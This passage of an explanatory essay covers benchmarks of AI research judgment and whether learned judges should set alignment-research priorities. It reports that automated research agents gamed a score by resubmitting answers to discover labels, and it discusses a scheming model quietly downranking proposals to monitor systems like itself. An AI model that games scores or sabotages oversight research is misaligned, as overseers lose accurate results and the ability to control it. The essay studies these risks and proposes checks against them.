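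A larger problem appeared on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The rubric required both researchers and models to judge a proposal on its merits and not by how well it answered the question. But the models' justifications relied mainly on fit with the question in 42% of cases for these pairs, compared with 5% when the two proposals answered different questions.

On those 18 pairs, five leading models were right 29% of the time on average, well below chance. An expert may find a proposal obvious if it answers a question very directly. In one of the recorded discussions, a researcher complained that such a proposal was "just executing the prompt". Hiding the question removed a bias and raised the models' average to 47%, about what guessing would give.

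The models' preferences also followed a different quality from the researchers' labels. Baig and colleagues asked the same five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' overall preferences correlated strongly with their importance ratings (0.56 to 0.83) and were almost unrelated to their novelty ratings. The researchers' labels correlated more with the models' novelty ratings (0.36 to 0.51) than with their importance ratings (at most 0.23).

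So the models could apparently recognise novelty, which the researchers valued, but gave it no weight when choosing. Whether this was a mistake depends on how much novelty should count, which a handful of people decided for TASTE.

### Preferences without outcomes

Each TASTE label records which proposal one researcher preferred, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see whether the preferred ones work better. This is a serious gap because Si and colleagues found that experts' scores for ideas hardly predicted the scores of the finished projects. A model that predicted results better than the researchers did would be marked wrong on TASTE wherever it disagreed with them.

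In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also entered two machine-written proposals in a real selection round for the Fellows Program without telling the selectors. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. The selectors did not notice that a model had written them. The researchers had picked these two from 40, so the middling rank shows what a model can achieve with human selection, and two proposals are too few to support broader conclusions.

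### Measuring taste by results

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured what a researcher's choices achieve instead of using preferences. They fixed the problem in advance, so their benchmark tests only tactical taste. The model under test plays the researcher and describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. The model under test then decides what to try next. Each run gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI.

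Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they published another task that they did not use. In it, the researcher has to choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about five billion, taken from unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A small model trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well it predicts good text in all nine languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. A sensible first experiment would give each language an equal share, repeating the Zulu text as needed. Later experiments could filter out spam or change the shares.

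For comparison, 24 experts worked with the same coding agent and the same budgets. At least two attempted each task, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn express taste as a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a result and the model matches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. If their final scores differ, the comparison uses the weaker one.

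Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3, so it needed a little under half as much experimental computing as the expert baseline. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because multipliers often vary by orders of magnitude between tasks. The estimate is also indirect, since Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 5.5 with the earlier Opus 5 and then converted the result into expert units. However, using the best expert attempt on each task favours the humans. Opus 5.5 was also cheaper, at an average of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

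The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months and has not accelerated. The speed at which models reach a good result has therefore improved faster than the quality of their final results.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation.

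The experts were still better at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, then discarded any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

### Is it only optimising a metric?

Jaffe and Sherburn raise this objection to their own benchmark. They write that progress on their tasks has come mainly from "shallow and moderate optimization", meaning better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods. Every task has a fast, reliable score, and none requires deciding whether that score is worth improving.

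To look for new ideas, they had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions. None contained a component missing from the published literature, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs or any of the experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined known parts, and 8% changed the structure of a known part. The lack of new components is therefore better evidence about the tasks, or about what anyone can do with 40 hours on one chip, than about a difference between people and models.

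A more telling experiment hid the metric on four tasks. The models knew that a score existed but not how it worked, and they received no scores during the run. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, either drop could be due to chance. No expert attempted this version, so human performance might have fallen as much. Still, the results suggest that part of the models' skill lies in using a score someone else supplied.

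Models have an advantage on such tasks but cannot yet replace researchers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model is far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures do not show that AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

### How both findings can hold

The two benchmarks tested different sets of models, but the contrast appears even within a single model. Opus 5 scored 51% on TASTE, no better than guessing, but roughly matched the best experts on the four tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn later used for the hidden-metric experiment.

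Feedback is a better explanation. Suppose a researcher has ten ideas for improving a model and only one of them works. Testing them in random order takes 5.5 experiments on average to find it, and ten experiments are always enough. Taste saves time, but a bad guess wastes only one experiment. Suppose instead that a research programme has to choose one of ten proposals and never learns how the others would have turned out. Choosing at random succeeds one time in ten, and the programme has no way to correct a mistake. TASTE tests judgment of this second kind, while the TasteVal tasks let a model learn from its mistakes.

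Models seem to choose experiments well when each result can guide the next choice. *IdeaTaste* fits this explanation. Its agents could not run experiments, and they matched researchers on the problem more often than on the approach, so models are not simply good at methods and bad at problems.

TASTE and TasteVal also use different labels. TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong. TasteVal measures success on a given problem, whether or not that problem matters. A model could be excellent at raising scores and still disagree with safety researchers about which projects to start, and either could be right.

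Forecasts of AI progress are sensitive to this distinction. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which estimates when AI systems will far exceed human abilities. The model's median date for this moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, but the new date assumes, among other things, that AI systems improve at choosing problems as quickly as at choosing experiments.

TASTE gives some reason to doubt that assumption. In its results, the six models released by April 2026 averaged 50%, and the 13 released between May and July averaged 53%. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so it could miss a modest improvement, but its results don't show anything like a doubling every three months.

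Carrying out both proposals in a sample of TASTE pairs would show whether the researchers or the models had made better choices. This would be expensive, and somebody would still have to judge which results mattered, because safety research often has no agreed way to score results.

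## Should learned judgment set priorities in alignment research?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, including future systems far more capable than today's. Laboratories and funders already have more proposals for such work than they can carry out, and models can write thousands more. A learned judge could decide which ones go ahead. Whether it should do so depends on how accurate it is and whether anyone would notice its mistakes.

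### Why alignment research is a hard case

Learning judgment requires examples, and alignment research has few. Tong and colleagues had 720,341 pairs of papers, and Gong and colleagues had more than 2,000 pitches even in their smallest field, but Baig and colleagues ended up with 92 pairs of safety proposals. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), lists this scarcity as an obstacle to automation, noting that the field is young and has few experts who could give feedback. Collecting more ratings would solve only part of the problem, because alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good. If the aim is to match the best human experts, Carlsmith asks "according to who?" they are the best.

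Some of the disagreement is about systems that nobody has built yet. A method that catches deception in today's models is valuable if later models deceive similarly, and nearly worthless if they don't. Two researchers can understand a proposal the same way but rank it differently because they have different expectations of future models. A judge trained on their rankings learns those expectations as well as their taste.

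In many fields, later results expose bad judgments. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, give the example of the ether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light needed to travel through. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. In alignment, the result that exposes a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system. Success is also hard to recognise, because if a safeguard is in place and no disaster follows, nobody can be sure the safeguard prevented one.

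Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call a task hard to supervise if it has no clear criteria and people make systematic errors in judging it. One example they give is dividing resources between research directions.

### When a score can settle the question

Some alignment problems do come with a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave one to a team of nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The problem is to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

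gap recovered = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to predict which chatbot answer people prefer, and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

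The agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail. A learned judge that had copied the researchers' expectations might have rejected those directions at the start. Wen and colleagues therefore suggest that diversity may matter more than taste for such problems. When they assigned each agent a different direction, the team improved faster and ended with a higher score than a team whose agents chose their own directions, because the agents that chose for themselves soon converged on a few approaches.

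But the agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One trick was to change a single answer, resubmit, and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. On a coding task, they ignored the weak teacher and ran the programs to see which ones worked. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. The best method carried over to new datasets in mathematics and coding, but when the researchers tried another top method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

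Human direction made little difference in a newer study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as flattery and deception, as measured by public benchmarks. Thirty runs that started from an experienced researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own starting point. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed ideas. That comparison favours the agents because they could test about 150 methods for each fault, while the researchers could not test their ideas.

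So when a score is reliable and takes few resources to compute, a laboratory hardly needs a judge to choose between methods, because it can try them. It still needs to choose the problem and decide whether the score measures anything that matters. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing ideas to designing such scores. They also hope automation will free people to work on vaguer and riskier projects. Those projects have no score, so a funder would want a learned judge for them.

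### The dispute over automating the rest

The plan to automate alignment research is older than these agents. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a team for it in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). They argued that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so methods that depend on human feedback will stop working. They planned to build a roughly human-level automated researcher and run it on vast amounts of computing power. Leike said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that they would then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence.

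Carlsmith also argues that if AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI while safety work still depends on a few slow humans, safety will fall behind. The alternatives to using AI for safety work are to hope that the problem is easy, to hope for plenty of time, or to arrange a long global pause, and Carlsmith would not count on any of them.

John Wentworth thinks the main obstacle to outsourcing alignment research to AI is the people who would direct it. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) begins with a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. A client this confused can't tell a good expert from a bad one and won't notice when the work is worthless, so trial and error doesn't help. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) summarises a later essay in which Wentworth argues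 that "slop", work that looks fine but isn't, is a likelier route to disaster than AI that schemes against people.

A review published with Wentworth's essay replies that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. If it weren't, the reviewer points out, someone who had solved alignment could not convince anyone else. People can therefore get some value from research they could not have done themselves, if they move slowly and examine each step.

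This reply works better for finished research than for priorities. A reader can follow a proof or rerun an experiment with less effort than it took to produce, but can check a ranking of 200 proposals only by judging the proposals again. Wentworth recommends that the people in charge learn more about the problem themselves, and he expects even partial understanding to help.

Carlsmith separates research by how people can check it. Some work only has to improve a number. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which experiments constrain what anyone can reasonably believe. The rest is conceptual, and people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, as in philosophy. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first and use it to find out which ways of supervising AI people can trust. For example, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test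 whether AI assistance helps people find them. The conceptual work would be automated later, with better methods of checking it. Carlsmith mentions prioritising between experimental projects as a use of conceptual work, so on this plan a laboratory would wait until late to let AI choose its projects.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the two kinds of work can be separated so neatly. Even a routine search for bad behaviour in a model requires choosing which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results. They argue that automation could produce convincing but false assurances of safety even if no model intends harm. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers catch. Models that share training data and methods may also make the same errors.

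Shared errors are a particular danger when one judge picks a whole research programme. Suppose it selects ten projects that each have a 20% chance of resting on a false theory of how models behave. If the ten theories are unrelated, the chance that all are false is about one in ten million. If the judge favours a single theory and all ten projects rest on it, that chance rises to 20%.

Bowkis and colleagues do not rule out automation. They propose training models on related tasks that people can check, such as predicting experimental results, but warn that nobody can yet verify that this skill carries over to the harder judgments. One test they suggest is to have a model judge completed projects that are too recent for it to know about, then compare its judgments with what happened.

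### Judging research on models like itself

A model trained to judge alignment research would have to rank proposals for monitoring, restricting and retraining systems like itself. A funder would normally not let a person with such a stake in the decision review the proposals.

The most worrying case is a scheming model, one that covertly works towards its own goals. Carlsmith notes that such a model might sabotage research or withhold good work, so evaluation must meet a higher standard than when the only worry is honest error. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming.

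A learned judge could easily hide sabotage in its rankings. The researchers who rated proposals for TASTE agreed on only 53% of comparisons before discussing them, so a judge that lowered its scores for the most effective monitoring projects would look like an expert with an unusual opinion. It could also justify the low scores by citing real weaknesses, since almost any proposal has one.

When people can't check an output, they have to rely on what they know about the process behind it. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems incapable of inventing one. For a learned judge, this evidence includes its training and its behaviour in other tests, but a scheming model could distort how it behaves in them.

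The bias could also be unintentional, since a model might have learned from its training text that certain kinds of oversight are crude or unnecessary. To look for either kind of bias, researchers could write pairs of proposals that differ only in the system they would restrict. For instance, one proposal might restrict the judge's own model family and the other a conventional computer program. A consistent difference in scores would be a warning sign, but finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because a capable scheming model might recognise the test and hide its bias.

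### What 60% accuracy would buy

Suppose a funder has 200 proposals and can afford 20. If quality and the judge's scores are jointly normal, pairwise accuracy a on random pairs determines the correlation r between them:

r = sin(π(a − ½))

The judge ranks a pair correctly when the difference in scores has the same sign as the difference in quality. If these two differences are normally distributed with correlation r, their signs match with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π, and solving for r gives the formula.

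The best model on TASTE, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, which gives r ≈ 0.31. The researchers were right an estimated 77% of the time, which gives r ≈ 0.75. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by r, as in the selection formula used earlier, gives the average for the 20 proposals with the highest scores, which is 0.54 standard deviations above the mean for the model and 1.32 for the researchers. The model's selection would contain about four of the 20 best proposals and the researchers' about ten, while a random draw would contain two.

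Both figures are optimistic, because the formula needs accuracy on random pairs. The TASTE pairs are easier than most, since Baig and colleagues chose them for clear differences in score. If two proposals differ in quality by d standard deviations, the judge picks the better one with probability

Φ(r × d / √(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose every pair in the test was two standard deviations apart. The same accuracies then imply much weaker judges, with r ≈ 0.18 for the model and 0.46 for the researchers.

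| Pairs in the accuracy test | Gain from a judge at 60% | Gain from a judge at 77% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.54 | 1.32 |
| All two standard deviations apart | 0.31 | 0.81 |

The researchers' own data also support this. When strongly confident researchers compared proposals for different questions, others agreed with them 79% of the time on pairs scored at least two points apart, but only 64% of the time when pairs one point apart were included. An accuracy of 64% would give a gain of about 0.75.

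This calculation also defines quality as what researchers prefer. Suppose their preferences have a correlation of 0.3 with what a project eventually achieves, and the model's judgments contain no other information about achievement. The gain of 0.54 then shrinks to 0.16 standard deviations of achievement, and the gain of 1.32 to 0.40. Even 0.3 may be too high, since experts' scores for ideas were poor predictors of the finished projects in the study by Si and colleagues.

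### What an error costs in each use

A judge this weak can still be useful where its mistakes do little harm. The safest use is to sort a long list of proposals for people to read. If they eventually read the whole list, a bad score only delays a good proposal.

Using the scores to discard proposals unread is riskier. If the judge's accuracy is really 60%, a funder who dropped the bottom quarter of the 200 would keep about 18 of the 20 best, or 17 under the less favourable assumption in the table. Dropping a quarter at random would keep 15, so using the judge would keep two or three more of the best proposals than a lottery, but still lose two or three. With an accuracy of 77%, if that held on random pairs, the funder could drop half the list and lose only about one of the best 20.

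As a second opinion, the judge works best if human reviewers record their own scores first. They can then reread the proposals where their scores differ most from the judge's, and if the judge's score is wrong, they lose some reading time. A wrong score does more harm if reviewers start to defer to the judge, and Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to face pressure to get through large volumes of AI-written work quickly. A funder could watch for deference by checking how often reviewers change their scores towards the judge's, and whether they do so as readily when someone has deliberately replaced its score with a wrong one.

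If the scores decide which projects get funded, an error can end a project, and the funder never learns what it would have achieved. The scores are not currently accurate enough to justify that risk in alignment research. A laboratory might accept it when choosing among many small, hour-long experiments with checkable results, because it can correct a bad choice after seeing the next result.

Using the judge to train a model that proposes research is the most dangerous of these uses. True quality can fall while the judge's scores keep rising, as happened with earlier reward models. For most alignment proposals, nobody has a better measure that would reveal the decline.

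### Guarding against the judge's mistakes

A funder that gives the scores some weight can still reserve some grants for proposals that scored badly. Suppose 16 of the 20 grants go to the highest scores and the other four go to a random draw from the remaining 184 proposals. With the 60% judge, the average gain falls from 0.54 to 0.45 standard deviations. With the 77% judge, it falls from 1.32 to 1.09. The reserve therefore lowers the average gain least when the judge is weak, which is also when the funder needs it most. It keeps some funding open to unfashionable directions, such as the ones that Wen and colleagues expected to fail. Instead of a lottery, the funder could let each reviewer pick one proposal that the judge ranked low.

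Several judges are better than one if they make different mistakes. For k judges with the same correlation r with quality, whose scores have a correlation of c with one another, the average score has a correlation with quality of

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

Suppose four judges each have r = 0.31. If their errors are unrelated, c is about 0.1, and using all four instead of one raises the gain from choosing 20 of the 200 proposals from 0.54 to about 0.96. If c is 0.8, because the judges learned from similar text and labels, the gain rises only to 0.59. Four prompts to one model would probably be closer to the second case. A more useful panel might combine a judge trained on researchers' preferences, another trained on the results of experiments, and a third from a different developer. People could also use these judges' disagreements to decide which proposals to read closely.

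The funder should also record every score before work begins and compare it with the outcome later. Chen, Wen and Kirchner propose training models to forecast whether an intervention will work before anyone runs it. These records would provide data to train and test such models. The outcomes have to be ones people can check, such as whether a result held up on a larger model or whether other teams adopted the method.

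The check needs the reserved places, because a funder that supports only high-scoring projects can't find out whether the low scores were right. If the true correlation is 0.31, a study needs about 80 projects, with scores spread over the whole range, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At 20 grants a year, funding that many projects takes four years, and the last ones then need time to finish. By then the laboratory will probably have replaced the judge, so it should also run each new judge on the old proposals, after making sure that the projects' results were not in the new judge's training data.
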